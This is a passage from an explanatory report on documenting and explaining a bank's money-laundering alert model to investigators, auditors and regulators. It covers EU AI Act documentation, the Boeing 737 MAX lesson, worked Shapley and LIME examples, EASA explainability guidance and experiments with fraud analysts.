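| Data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data | Where appropriate, specifications for input data and relevant information about the data sets |
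| Performance | Test procedures, signed and dated reports, why the measures are suitable, accuracy for particular groups | Accuracy to expect, what could affect it and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups |
| Risks | Foreseeable unintended outcomes; the risk management system | Circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks |
| Understanding the output | Technical measures that help deployers interpret it | Those measures, and information for interpreting the output and using it appropriately |
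| Human oversight | Assessment of the measures needed | The measures |
| Changes | Changes planned in advance, and relevant changes over the system's life | Changes planned in advance |
| Operation | Hardware, software versions, plan for monitoring after release | Computing resources, expected lifetime, maintenance, how to collect and interpret logs |
| Legal evidence | Standards applied; declaration that the system conforms to EU law | No equivalent |

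The two lists share many subjects but serve different purposes. Readers of the technical file need the provider's reasons and test reports to judge whether its work was sound. Readers of the instructions have to use the system, so knowing what accuracy to expect matters more to them than knowing how the provider measured it. Annex IV also requires the technical file to include a copy of the instructions, which lets an authority compare the two.

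Article 13 has two gaps as a model for an operator-level explanation. First, the instructions need not include the history of past changes, which belongs only in the file. A provider could therefore issue correct new instructions without pointing out what changed, and experienced users, who have the least reason to reread them, might miss it. Second, the instructions are written for the deployer, which is an organisation. They may get no further than the bank's IT department, so the bank still has to turn them into something an investigator can use on K's case.

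Neither set of requirements applies yet. Under the 2026 amendment to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's list of high-risk systems (Annex III) and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product safety law. Systems already in use by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

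The Dutch Banking Association points out that money-laundering detection is not on the high-risk list, so K's bank has no duty under the Act to produce either document for this model. Annex III, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does list systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. If K's bank started using the money-laundering score for loan applications, the system could become high-risk, so the entry on excluded uses has some legal significance. A banking group with an insurance business has to check separately, because risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance have no equivalent fraud exception, according to the law firm William Fry.

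The lists are still useful to a bank outside their scope. Annex IV covers human oversight more directly than the Dutch baseline does. Most banks also lend money, so they may need documentation in this form for another system by the end of 2027.

### Documentation for models that someone else built

A bank that builds on another company's model, such as a language model that drafts text for investigators, can't write most of these entries itself, because it doesn't know how the developer trained the model. The AI Act therefore requires providers of general-purpose AI models to supply information to authorities and to "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* lists the information for authorities, which varies with the model's size and risk profile. Mishcon de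 Reya's *Annex 12 Transparency Information Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (b)* lists what downstream providers need, starting with the tasks the model should perform, the kinds of system it can go into and the policies on acceptable use.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, combines the two lists in a single Model Documentation Form for providers to fill in. Marks beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities or downstream providers. The acceptable use policy, for example, is for all three, while the energy used in training is only for the AI Office and national authorities. Authorities have to request their items. Providers that sign the code also commit to updating the form and keeping earlier versions until ten years after the model's release.

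This is a sensible design for a bank to copy, because the provider records each fact once and decides at the same time who should receive it. But everyone entitled to an item receives the same wording, so someone still has to write a version for the bank's own staff.

Providers also publish documentation voluntarily, usually as model cards, which are short descriptions of trained models in a format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. In *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues studied the cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. A validator at a bank would probably turn first to the sections on limitations and evaluation. The study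 measured whether developers had filled in each section, not whether the contents were correct.

The largest companies don't necessarily do better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored major developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Scores ranged from 14 to 95 and averaged 40, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had revised the indicators, so part of the fall may reflect a stricter test. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the use and effects of their models after release. Both studies cover public information, and a bank may be able to obtain more by contract. It would do well to ask before signing and to record in its own documentation whatever it couldn't find out.

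### The Boeing 737 MAX: a change that the manuals did not describe

Documentation that is complete when written can also be wrong by the time someone relies on it. Official investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX describe a case with fatal consequences. The system was conventional rule-based automation, not AI, but the same sequence of events can happen with an AI system.

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In Boeing's original design, it acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the g-force and the angle between the wing and the airflow were high. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. After these changes, a false reading from a single angle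 sensor was enough to activate it.

In March 2016, Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. According to the 2020 final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been redesigned. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

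Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond. This was one of nine contributing factors, along with reliance on a single sensor, so better manuals might not have been enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found that Boeing's certification documents did not treat MCAS as one complete function. The information was extensive but fragmented, which made the system hard to assess.

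Poor record-keeping is only part of the explanation. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the change. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. No filing system will stop people from withholding information, but a change is harder to withhold when the system automatically notifies everyone whose approval depended on the old version.

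The decision to leave something out of the manual is perhaps the most useful part of the case for other organisations. It is reasonable to leave out a function that operators will almost never encounter. But the decision depends on a fact about the system, and people tend not to record why they left something out. Suppose K's bank omits a feature from its work instructions because it matters in fewer than 1% of alerts, and after retraining the same feature is the main cause of 20% of them. A reviewer who checks the instructions line by line will find no error, because everything in them is still true. The bank will notice the problem only if it recorded "fewer than 1%" as the reason for the omission.

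### One record, several versions

The bank can avoid much of this by keeping one record of the facts and deriving every text from it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes this as a design pattern. Each audience has its own view, linked to versioned claims, assumptions and test results. The view shows what has been simplified and gives access to the supporting material or to someone who can explain it. When a claim or its evidence changes, the people responsible review every view that depends on it.

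At K's bank, one item in the record could be the share of alerts that led to a report: 300 of 2,000, or 15%, with the month, the model version and the person responsible. Several texts would then use the same item:

- The investigator's screen shows that about 15 in 100 alerts lead to a report.
- The coordinator's overview breaks the 15% down by score.
- The owner's monthly summary compares it with earlier months and with the 12% limit.
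- The validator's documentation gives the two counts, the period and the query that produced them.

If 260 of the next month's 2,000 alerts lead to reports, the share is 13%. The bank can look up the four places that use the old figure instead of relying on someone to remember them. It also has to keep the old versions, because an auditor who examines K's case two years later needs to know what the investigator saw at the time, and the screen may have changed since.

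This takes discipline more than special software. Each fact needs an identifier, an owner, a date and a model version, and each text needs a list of the facts it uses, including those that justified leaving something out. A spreadsheet could be enough for a small bank, but probably not for one with dozens of models.

Zhu and colleagues tested their pattern only on hypothetical cases, so there is no evidence yet that it keeps explanations more accurate in practice. They also note that the links take work to maintain, that one text may be enough when readers have similar needs, and, more seriously, that a shared account can become the authorised interpretation that nobody questions. If the 15% is wrong because of a mistake in the query, all four texts will agree on the wrong figure. Zhu and colleagues suggest independent accounts where adversarial scrutiny is needed. At K's bank, the validator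 should therefore recompute the figure from the case files instead of copying it from the record.

Different explanation methods can give incompatible descriptions of the same model. To address this, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, propose maintaining a simpler, readable model made of rules, rather than running a new analysis for each question. The rules must match the original model on every case observed so far. Whenever a new case contradicts them, an algorithm revises them, and the record shows how they changed. Developers, operators and auditors all query the same set of rules.

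This would prevent an investigator and an auditor from receiving conflicting explanations of K's score. The standard is stricter than usual, since most simplified models only have to approximate the original. But agreement on past cases doesn't guarantee agreement on the next one, and Müller and colleagues don't claim that the rules reveal how the original model works. They demonstrated the method on one neural network and one task. They also assume that the model stays fixed, so a bank that retrains every year would have to check the whole set of rules against the new model, and perhaps start again.

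### Which changes should trigger a rewrite

The Dutch Banking Association distinguishes between scheduled retraining on recent data (a periodic refresh), retraining in response to a problem, and redevelopment, which changes the design. Explanations may need rewriting even after a periodic refresh, because it can change which features matter most and how many alerts lead to a report, while every definition in the documentation remains correct.

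Some of the most important changes don't involve the model at all, such as a move to the automatic closing that Gerlings and Constantiou studied. For the example model, the main triggers could look like this:

| Change | Update in the technical documentation | Check in the operator-level explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model with the same features | Version, data period, test results | The 15%; which feature groups matter most; reasons for past omissions |
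| Developers add, remove or redefine a feature | Definition, source, related risk, tests | Names on the screen, work instructions, training |
| The bank moves the threshold | Reason, alternatives, accepted loss | The 15%; what an alert now means |
| The bank changes what counts as a label | Definition, date, effect on the results | What a high score measures |
| The bank starts closing low-scoring alerts automatically | Purpose, oversight, responsibility, approval | Which alerts no longer arrive, and where to find the reason for a closure |
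| Another department changes a data source or payment system | Data flow, quality checks | Errors that investigators should look out for |
| Results worsen although nobody has changed anything | Monitoring results, known limits | The 15%; a warning until the developers find the cause |

The last two rows are the hardest to act on, because the model team hasn't made a decision that would remind it to update the documentation. The bank has to rely on its monitoring to detect falling results. A department that changes a data source has to know that the model depends on it, so the list of sources in the documentation should name a contact in each department.

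A reasonable rule is to write new text only if knowing about a change would lead a reader to decide or do something differently. If developers rewrite part of the code and all scores stay the same, an entry in the change log is enough. The developers shouldn't apply this rule by themselves, because they know the model too well to predict what will surprise an investigator. Before the new version goes into use, whoever is responsible for the work instructions should have to confirm that the instructions need no change.

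## Explaining a single alert to the person who must decide

When an investigator opens K's case, the model has produced only a score of 0.97. The bank has to turn that score into an explanation that helps the investigator decide, within about 90 minutes, whether to close the alert or report K. It has to choose whether to show the score, which reasons to give, how to word them and how to connect each one to K's payments. The work instructions have to cover anything the bank can't explain on the screen.

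### Whether to show the score

Investigators only see customers who scored above 0.90, so all the scores look alarming and similar, but the differences matter. According to the figures in the bank's threshold entry, 1,100 of the 2,000 monthly alerts score above 0.95, and 220 of those (20%) lead to a report. The other 900 lead to 80 reports (9%). An investigator couldn't guess from K's score of 0.97 that alerts in that range lead to reports about twice as often as alerts in the range below, but still only one time in five.

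It is therefore more useful to show what happened to similar alerts: "About 20 in 100 alerts in this range lead to a report." The bank can calculate this figure from its own records and show the score itself only to developers and validators.

Even this figure could sway investigators, and the effect could grow over time. The Dutch Banking Association suggests using analysts' outcomes as labels when retraining a model. If investigators report more customers in the top range because the figure led them to expect it, developers will train the next model on decisions that the previous one influenced. The 20% might then rise without the bank catching any more money laundering. As a precaution, the bank could show the figure only after the investigator has recorded a first view of the case, but it would need an experiment to find out whether that improves decisions.

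### Dividing K's score between two reasons

The usual way to explain a score is to list the features that contributed most to it. The best-known method for computing the contributions uses Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1953 how to divide a joint gain among the members of a group. Here the members are the features, and the gain is the difference between K's score and a typical customer's.

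Suppose the example model uses only two groups of features. One measures cash deposits, and the other measures how many of a customer's payments are round amounts, such as €500 or €1,000. The developers run the model on four versions of K. For each group, a version has either K's own values or a typical customer's.

Many models compute their result in log-odds and then convert it to a score between 0 and 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to one minus the score. A score of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and the alert threshold of 0.90 corresponds to about 2.2.

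| Groups with K's own values | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Cash deposits only | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Round amounts only | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Both | 3.5 | 0.97 |

K's log-odds are 7.0 higher than the typical customer's. How much of this is due to cash depends on the order in which the developers put K's values back:

- If cash comes first, it raises the log-odds from −3.5 to 1.5, a gain of 5.0. Round amounts then raise them from 1.5 to 3.5, a gain of 2.0.
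- If round amounts come first, they raise the log-odds from −3.5 to −3.0, a gain of 0.5. Cash then raises them from −3.0 to 3.5, a gain of 6.5.

Neither order is more correct than the other, so the Shapley value is the average of the two:

- Cash deposits: (5.0 + 6.5) / 2 = 5.75
- Round amounts: (2.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25

The contributions add up to 7.0, of which cash accounts for 82% and round amounts for 18%. Shapley proved that averaging over all orders is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares must add up to the whole and that a member who never changes the result must receive nothing.

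The two orders give different answers because the groups reinforce each other. Cash alone adds 5.0 and round amounts alone add 0.5, but together they add 7.0, which is 1.5 more than their sum. The Shapley calculation splits this extra 1.5 equally between the groups. Without the extra 1.5, K's log-odds would be 2.0 and the score 0.88, too low for an alert. An investigator could not tell from the two percentages that K is under review because of large cash deposits *in round amounts*.

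Two groups require only four runs of the model, but 20 groups would require more than a million, each on a different version of K. SHAP, which one of the Dutch banks used for its investigators, is a family of techniques for calculating or estimating Shapley values without running the model on every version.

### A small share can still decide the alert

The system would not have raised the alert on K without the round amounts, but an investigator who reads "cash deposits 82%, round amounts 18%" would probably treat them as a detail. If the developers replace K's round amounts with a typical customer's values, the log-odds fall to 1.5 and the score falls from 0.97 to 0.82, below the alert threshold of 0.90. Replacing the cash deposits instead would lower the score to 0.05, so the alert depended on both.

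This affects how many reasons the bank should show. The Dutch Banking Association's sample display shows three reasons, which together account for 98% of the score. A bank might instead list reasons until they cover 80% of the score. For K, that rule would show only the cash deposits. The investigator might then learn that K runs a market stall, accept that as the explanation for the cash and close the alert without looking at the round amounts.

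A better rule is to show the largest contributors and any other group whose removal would take the score below the threshold. This requires one more run of the model for each group.

The removal test can't replace the contributions. If a customer's cash deposits and payments to a high-risk country would each be enough for an alert, removing either group leaves the score above 0.90. By the removal test, neither group is necessary, even though together they explain the whole alert and both would appear in the contributions.

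Some features lower the score, and the Dutch Banking Association treats these "risk reducers" as a separate category. A feature based on payments to government agencies, for example, may point to low-risk behaviour. Such features could well help an investigator looking for an innocent explanation, but they make percentages hard to read. If three groups of features contributed 6.5, 1.5 and −1.0, their shares of the total would be 93%, 21% and −14%. It is simpler to label the groups in words as the main reason, a reason that was also necessary, and a reason against an alert. Anyone who wants the percentages can open them separately.

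### LIME and counterfactual explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues, 2021) describes LIME, another way to compute contributions. LIME alters the feature values of a single case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model only has to be accurate near that case, so altered versions that resemble the original are given more weight.

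A miniature version for K can use the same four rows. Suppose the real K counts fully, each version that differs in one group counts half, and the version that differs in both counts a quarter. The best-fitting sum is then:

log-odds ≈ −4.17 + 6.0 (for K's cash deposits) + 1.5 (for K's round amounts)

LIME would therefore attribute 80% to cash and 20% to round amounts. The formula gives 3.33 for K instead of the correct 3.5, because a simple sum can't reproduce the extra effect of the combination. If all four versions counted equally, the contributions would be 5.75 and 1.25, the same as the Shapley values. In practice LIME uses many altered versions, and the result depends on how the developers generate and weight them.

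A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have led to a different outcome. For K, it could be "If K's deposits had been in ordinary amounts, there would have been no alert." Ordinary cash deposits would have had the same effect. An alert usually has more than one counterfactual, and the bank should leave out changes that make no sense in practice, such as a customer making 30 deposits with a total value of zero.

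| Method | Operator's question | Answer for K |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | What raised K's score most, compared with a typical customer? | Cash deposits (5.75), then round amounts (1.25) |
| LIME | What matters most to the score among customers very similar to K? | Cash deposits (6.0), then round amounts (1.5) |
| Counterfactual | What would have had to be different for there to be no alert? | Ordinary amounts or ordinary cash deposits |

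An investigator opening the case mainly needs the answer to the Shapley question, to know where to look first. The answer to LIME's question is probably more useful to a developer studying how the model treats a certain type of customer. The counterfactual becomes useful once the investigator has learned more about the case. If they find that the bank's software recorded K's deposits twice, for instance, they will want to know whether K would be under review with the correct figures.

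A counterfactual is easy to misuse, though. Suppose K has a good explanation for the round amounts. Without them the score would be 0.82, and the investigator might conclude that the alert should never have been raised and close it. But a score of 0.82 only means that the system wouldn't have raised an alert. The bank has no estimate of how many customers with such scores should be reported. None of the three methods can establish whether K is laundering money.

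### What the contributions depend on

A contribution is measured against a **reference population**, represented here by the typical customer whose values replaced K's. Suppose K does run a market stall, and the developers compare K with other market traders. Traders pay in a lot of cash, so the log-odds with neither of K's own values would start higher, perhaps at −1.0. They might be 0.0 with round amounts only, and stay at 1.5 with cash only and 3.5 with both. Cash would then contribute 3.0 and round amounts 1.5, or 67% and 33%.

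The score hasn't changed, and both explanations are correct. One shows why K stands out among all customers, and the other why K stands out among traders. The comparison with traders is probably more useful to an investigator who already knows K's occupation, provided the bank's occupation records are reliable. Both reasons are necessary for the alert under either comparison, which is another argument for including that test.

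Psychoula and colleagues tested how the choice of reference data affects SHAP explanations, using a public set of card payments, of which 3.49% were fraudulent. They trained eight models and explained one fraudulent payment, taking first only normal payments and then only fraudulent ones as the reference. The explanations stayed fairly consistent for simple models, such as logistic regression and a decision tree, but changed more for random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. The researchers point out that fraud detection has no common reference point like the all-black image used in image processing, and they recommend choosing one that users find understandable and reliable.

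The percentages depend on the scale used to calculate them. If the developers calculate K's Shapley values from the scores in the last column of the table instead of the log-odds, cash receives 91% and round amounts 9%. Converting log-odds to a score compresses differences near 0 and 1, so a gain of 2.0 in log-odds adds little to a score that is already high. An investigator should never have to compare percentages calculated on different scales, and the technical documentation should record which scale the bank uses.

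The total cash deposited, the number of deposits and the largest deposit tend to rise together. If the cash group contains five correlated features like these and the developers list them separately, each might receive 1.15 of the group's 5.75. Round amounts, at 1.25, would then be at the top of the list, and the investigator would start with them instead of the cash deposits.

Correlation between features can also produce customers who could not exist. If the developers keep K's total but replace the number of deposits with a typical customer's, the model may be scoring someone who paid in €46,200 through no deposits. It has never been fitted to such a customer, so the result means little. Replacing the five features together as a group avoids both problems within the group. The developers should calculate the contribution for the group as a whole, because adding up the contributions of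 single features can give a different result. Some overlap remains between the groups, since K's round amounts are themselves cash deposits.

In the card fraud study, SHAP and LIME found similar top features but ranked them differently. The researchers compared both with the ten most important features of a logistic regression. LIME matched seven and SHAP matched eight, and SHAP's ranking was closer on average. This is weak evidence that SHAP is more faithful, because another model may rely on different features than the logistic regression, and the explanation of a single payment doesn't have to match a global ranking. A more direct reason for caution with LIME is that, on data with many categories, such as card types, its simple model gave results that differed widely from the prediction it was supposed to explain.

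Showing investigators two conflicting lists would leave them to resolve the conflict. The developers can instead compare the methods on past alerts before the display goes into use. If the top group often changes, the display should show the leading groups without ranking them. In K's case, 82% and 80% both support calling cash the main reason, but the exact figure is uncertain.

Psychoula and colleagues also measured how long one explanation took. With 600 payments as the reference, SHAP took about 4 seconds for logistic regression and 120 seconds for gradient boosting. LIME took between 4 and 5 seconds for every model they tried it on. A larger reference set generally makes SHAP more reliable but slower. With 4,000 payments, SHAP took 242 seconds for gradient boosting.

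They considered SHAP with 600 payments one of the best compromises, partly because it took about as long as LIME. It did for the simplest models, but for gradient boosting it took 23 times as long. These figures are also old and come from a version of SHAP that works with any model. Versions designed for models made of decision trees are much faster.

One such machine would need about 67 hours a month to explain 2,000 alerts at 120 seconds each. K's bank could accept that because it checks payments after they have gone through, but a bank that has to decide whether to stop a card payment could not wait two minutes for each explanation.

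### Finding words for the reasons

As well as a plain name for each feature group, the text should include K's actual figures, whether they are unusually high or low, and something to compare them with. The name "cash deposits" doesn't show whether K paid in an unusually large or small amount. "Abnormal cash patterns" could mean one enormous deposit or 30 small ones, which an investigator would handle differently.

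A feature's effect on the score is easier to explain if it always goes in the same direction. The Dutch Banking Association notes that developers can enforce this when they build the model, for example by ensuring that more cash never lowers the score. Without that constraint, an investigator who reads "high cash deposits" can't be sure that a smaller amount would have looked less suspicious.

Features can be grouped by behaviour or by risk. The same features could appear as "many cash deposits in round amounts" or as "possible structuring". Naming the risk connects the alert to the bank's policy, but it also suggests a conclusion before the investigator has looked at the payments. It seems better to describe the behaviour on the screen and explain the related risks in the work instructions.

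The list should leave out features that nobody can explain, however much they contribute. The card fraud data had 433 features, and Psychoula and colleagues used only 24, chosen because some description of them was available. Even some of these had names like "M1", and the data's providers could not explain every feature because of their security terms. A bank that buys data from another company may face the same problem. It should find out what a feature means before building it into the model, because it can't write a useful label for a feature it doesn't understand.

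The best people to test a name are investigators who weren't involved in choosing it. The Dutch Banking Association also recommends consulting analysts when designing the features, to learn which data they look at in an investigation and how they interpret it. An investigator is then more likely to be able to check the reason on the screen against K's account.

### Why performance metrics don't help

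Adding the developers' test results to the screen would not help an investigator tell K from the next customer, because the results describe the model over many customers and are the same for both. Recall also depends on the cases the model missed, which the investigator will never see.

Such figures are also hard to interpret without training. One of the models in the card fraud study had a precision of 0.94 and an AUC of 0.62. The AUC measures how well a model ranks fraudulent payments above normal ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An investigator would think the model excellent from the precision alone but poor from the AUC alone.

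The exception is the share of alerts that lead to a report. This is also a form of precision, but it concerns the alerts that investigators handle, and they can understand it as a count of past cases. The Dutch Banking Association suggests that dashboards could also show how often alerts from each feature group lead to a report. If alerts about round amounts rarely do, investigators would benefit from knowing, as long as the figure is based on enough cases.

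### From the reason to the transactions

For K, the screen could contain the following:

> About 20 in 100 similar alerts lead to a report. The main reason for this alert is high cash deposits. K paid in €46,200 in 31 deposits over the past three months, while half of all customers paid in less than €200 (link to the 31 deposits). The alert would not have been raised without the round amounts. Ten of K's 11 deposits last month were multiples of €500 (link to the ten deposits). The model does not use K's occupation or anything K has told the bank.

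A fixed template is enough for this text. Having a language model write it would add risks of its own.

Without the links, the investigator has to search three months of payments for the ones that produced the reason, and may settle on the wrong ones. The system should save the list of payments when it calculates the score. If it searches for them again when the investigator opens the case, late bookings and corrections may have changed the result, so the deposits on the screen may no longer add up to €46,200.

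Some features, such as the standard deviation of K's deposits, have no obvious list of relevant payments because every deposit affects them. The system could show all the deposits in order of size and highlight those furthest from K's usual amount. If a feature measures something that didn't happen, such as the absence of salary payments, the screen should show this and link to the period the system checked.

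The last line of the display is there because investigators can't otherwise know what information the model lacks. K's occupation could explain most of the cash, but an investigator who assumes the model already accounts for it might not check it.

### What the work instructions must add

The screen shows what is particular to K. The instructions contain what is true of every alert of the same kind, so investigators can learn it in advance. An entry for one feature group could look like this:

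> The reason "Round amounts" appears when an unusually large share of a customer's deposits in the past month were multiples of €500. People who split criminal cash into several deposits sometimes pay in such amounts. Common innocent explanations are that the customer keeps coins and small notes as change and pays in the rest, or pays in a fixed sum every week. To check, you can look at deposits from the same month last year and compare the total with the turnover in the customer's file. The customer's occupation is not enough by itself to clear the alert, because a market trader can also launder money.

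The entry gives the investigator a way to test an innocent explanation, not just think of one. The final line addresses the mistake of closing K's alert as soon as the market stall comes up.

The instructions also have to explain how to read the display. Investigators need to know that the comparison is with all customers (if that is what the bank chose), that the main reason shown explains the score and isn't evidence of a crime, and that a reason with a small share may still have been necessary. They also need to know that the list isn't a complete plan for the investigation. If K has sent money to a company under investigation and the model has no feature for that, the payment won't appear among the reasons, but it may matter more than everything on the screen.

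The reason in K's file has to be about K. The investigator could write that K paid in €46,200 in three months, that K's declared turnover was a third of that, and that K's explanation for the difference was implausible. An auditor could check each part of this without knowing anything about the model. Statements about the score, such as "the model gave a high score for cash deposits" or "the score would have been 0.82 without round amounts", don't justify reporting anyone or closing the alert.

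Finally, investigators need to know what to do when the explanation seems wrong. If the linked deposits don't match the amount on the screen, they should have someone to contact and be able to continue with the case in the meantime. The Dutch Banking Association recommends asking analysts for feedback on the clarity, usability and relevance of the explanations, and recording the alert's outcome. A field for "reason unclear" or "reason incorrect" would let the bank collect this feedback by feature group. A group with many complaints probably needs a new name or a different definition.

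### When the operator has seconds

A pilot may have only seconds to take in an explanation, while an investigator can spend several minutes on it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed separate requirements for explanations to people who use an AI system in operation and to those who build or investigate it. It set them out in detail in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024.

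In that paper, EASA uses *operational explainability* to mean giving end users, such as flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, understandable information about how a system reached its results. *Development and post-ops explainability* is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who need deeper insight into the design. Its aims include finding remaining bias and checking that the model has no unintended behaviour. It also requires recorded data, which on an aircraft must survive a crash, so that investigators can reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the system's interactions with the crew.

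The division is close to the one between an operator-level explanation and technical documentation, but EASA goes further on timing. It expects a short explanation when the user doesn't have time to absorb a long one. In a time-critical situation, it sees no need for or benefit from a real-time explanation, and the system can explain afterwards. But a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew before doing so, because lowering the gear affects how the aircraft performs and could startle them. Crews should also be able to request more detail when they need it.

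Crew training fills some of the gap. Pilots who know how a system works can often interpret its actions without an explanation at the time, which EASA calls "latent explainability". Training should also cover what to do when the system detects that its inputs are outside the conditions it was designed for. A bank's work instructions could likewise tell staff what to do when a customer opened an account two weeks ago and has almost no data for features that cover three months.

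How much explanation the user needs also depends on who has authority. EASA asks for no additional explanation when AI only improves an existing traffic display, but it does when a system helps the crew choose where to divert. A fully autonomous system has no end user to explain an action to, but engineers and investigators still need explanations. The alerts that the bank in Gerlings and Constantiou's study closed automatically are a similar case.

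EASA also requires explanations to be valid. Issue 02 gives guidance on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but no method for demonstrating validity. The disagreements between SHAP and LIME suggest why validity is difficult to establish. A short, clear and well-timed explanation can still be wrong, and a pilot has less opportunity than a bank investigator to notice the error.

Newer texts have followed, but none is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). According to Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*, the proposal again covers the relevance, validity, detail and timing of explanations, and requires some before a decision and allows others afterwards. The consultation closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares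 for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

The latest version of the concept paper is Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, with comments invited until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), it extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, reports that it keeps the division between operational and development explainability. The objectives have new numbers (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026), so a company that cites one by number should also state the issue.

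Some bank decisions have to be made at a speed closer to the cockpit's. An analyst who has to release or block a card payment while the customer waits at the till can't read 31 deposits. There may be time for only one line with the main reason, such as "first payment in this country, ten minutes after one at home". The bank then has to teach analysts the common patterns and innocent explanations beforehand, and save the full explanation for whoever reviews the decision the next day.

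## Testing whether explanations help operators

To find out whether the explanation on K's screen improves investigators' decisions, K's bank has to compare the decisions they make with and without it. The explanation looks useful, and investigators may well say they like it, but neither shows that it improves their decisions. Researchers have run such comparisons with fraud analysts, who review card payments much as K's investigator reviews an alert.

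### Setting up the comparison

The bank first has to decide what counts as an improvement. Accuracy can be as misleading a measure of investigators as it is of the model. If 15 of 100 alerts involve customers who should be reported, an investigator who closes every alert unread is right 85% of the time. An investigator who reviews all 100, misses 3 of the 15 and needlessly reports 12 other customers is also right 85% of the time. If the bank considers a missed report ten times as bad as a needless one, closing everything gets 150 penalty points and the careful review gets 42. The bank should count the two kinds of error separately, weight each by how serious it is, and measure the time per case. It has to fix the weights before the test, because someone who has seen the results could choose weights that favour the explanation.

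The bank also needs to know which decisions were correct. With card fraud, this usually becomes clear when the cardholder disputes the payment. Money laundering has no equivalent, and the original investigator's decision is not a reliable reference because that investigator saw the model's output. It would be better for two senior investigators to review each test case in full, without the score or the explanation, and settle any disagreement.

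The participants should be the bank's own investigators, and the cases should be real alerts with the usual share of reports. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research on the risks of substitutes, in which neither people's success at a stand-in task, such as predicting the model's output, nor their own ratings of the explanations showed how well explanations would help them with a real task.

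The bank then assigns the cases at random to four versions of the screen, which researchers call arms.

| Arm | What the investigator sees | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | K's transactions and file | – | – |
| Score | The same, plus the score or the share of similar alerts that led to a report | Data alone | The effect of the score |
| Explanation | The same, plus the reasons for the score | Score | What the reasons add to the score |
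| Placebo | The same, but with reasons that had nothing to do with the score | Explanation | Whether the content of the reasons matters, or only their presence |

The test includes a placebo because any extra text may make investigators slow down and think, or feel more certain. The placebo's statements should look like those in the real explanations, for example that K opened the account on a Tuesday. They should also be true, because investigators would soon spot false figures and stop reading. The bank should use closed alerts for this arm, since a useless explanation on a live case could lead to a missed report. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that very few studies of explanations include a placebo.

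Investigators who see only the data will still know that the model gave the customer a high score, because alerts require one. Comparing them with investigators who also see the score therefore measures only what the exact figure adds.

### Two experiments with the same three analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts accepted or declined past payments to an online retailer. The retailer's system decides the clear cases automatically, so the analysts saw payments from the middle band of scores, where the model is least certain. They reviewed 200 payments with the transaction data alone and then 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they reviewed 300 with each of three explanation methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. The researchers chose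 the payments so that half were fraudulent.

The analysts were right 62% of the time with data alone and 51% with the score. With explanations, accuracy was 57% for TreeInterpreter, 59% for LIME and 60% for SHAP. Decisions took an average of 60 seconds with data alone, 45 with the score and between 43 and 50 with explanations. The score seemed to make the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. But the fall from 62% to 51% was the only statistically significant difference in accuracy, meaning one that chance would rarely produce, and it met the researchers' 10% threshold but not the usual 5%.

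Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2021 experiment, tested the same three analysts again on payments they had not seen. This time each arm had 500 payments, 15% of them fraudulent, as in the retailer's real workload. The analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. Of the two placebo arms, one listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the payment's time stamp.

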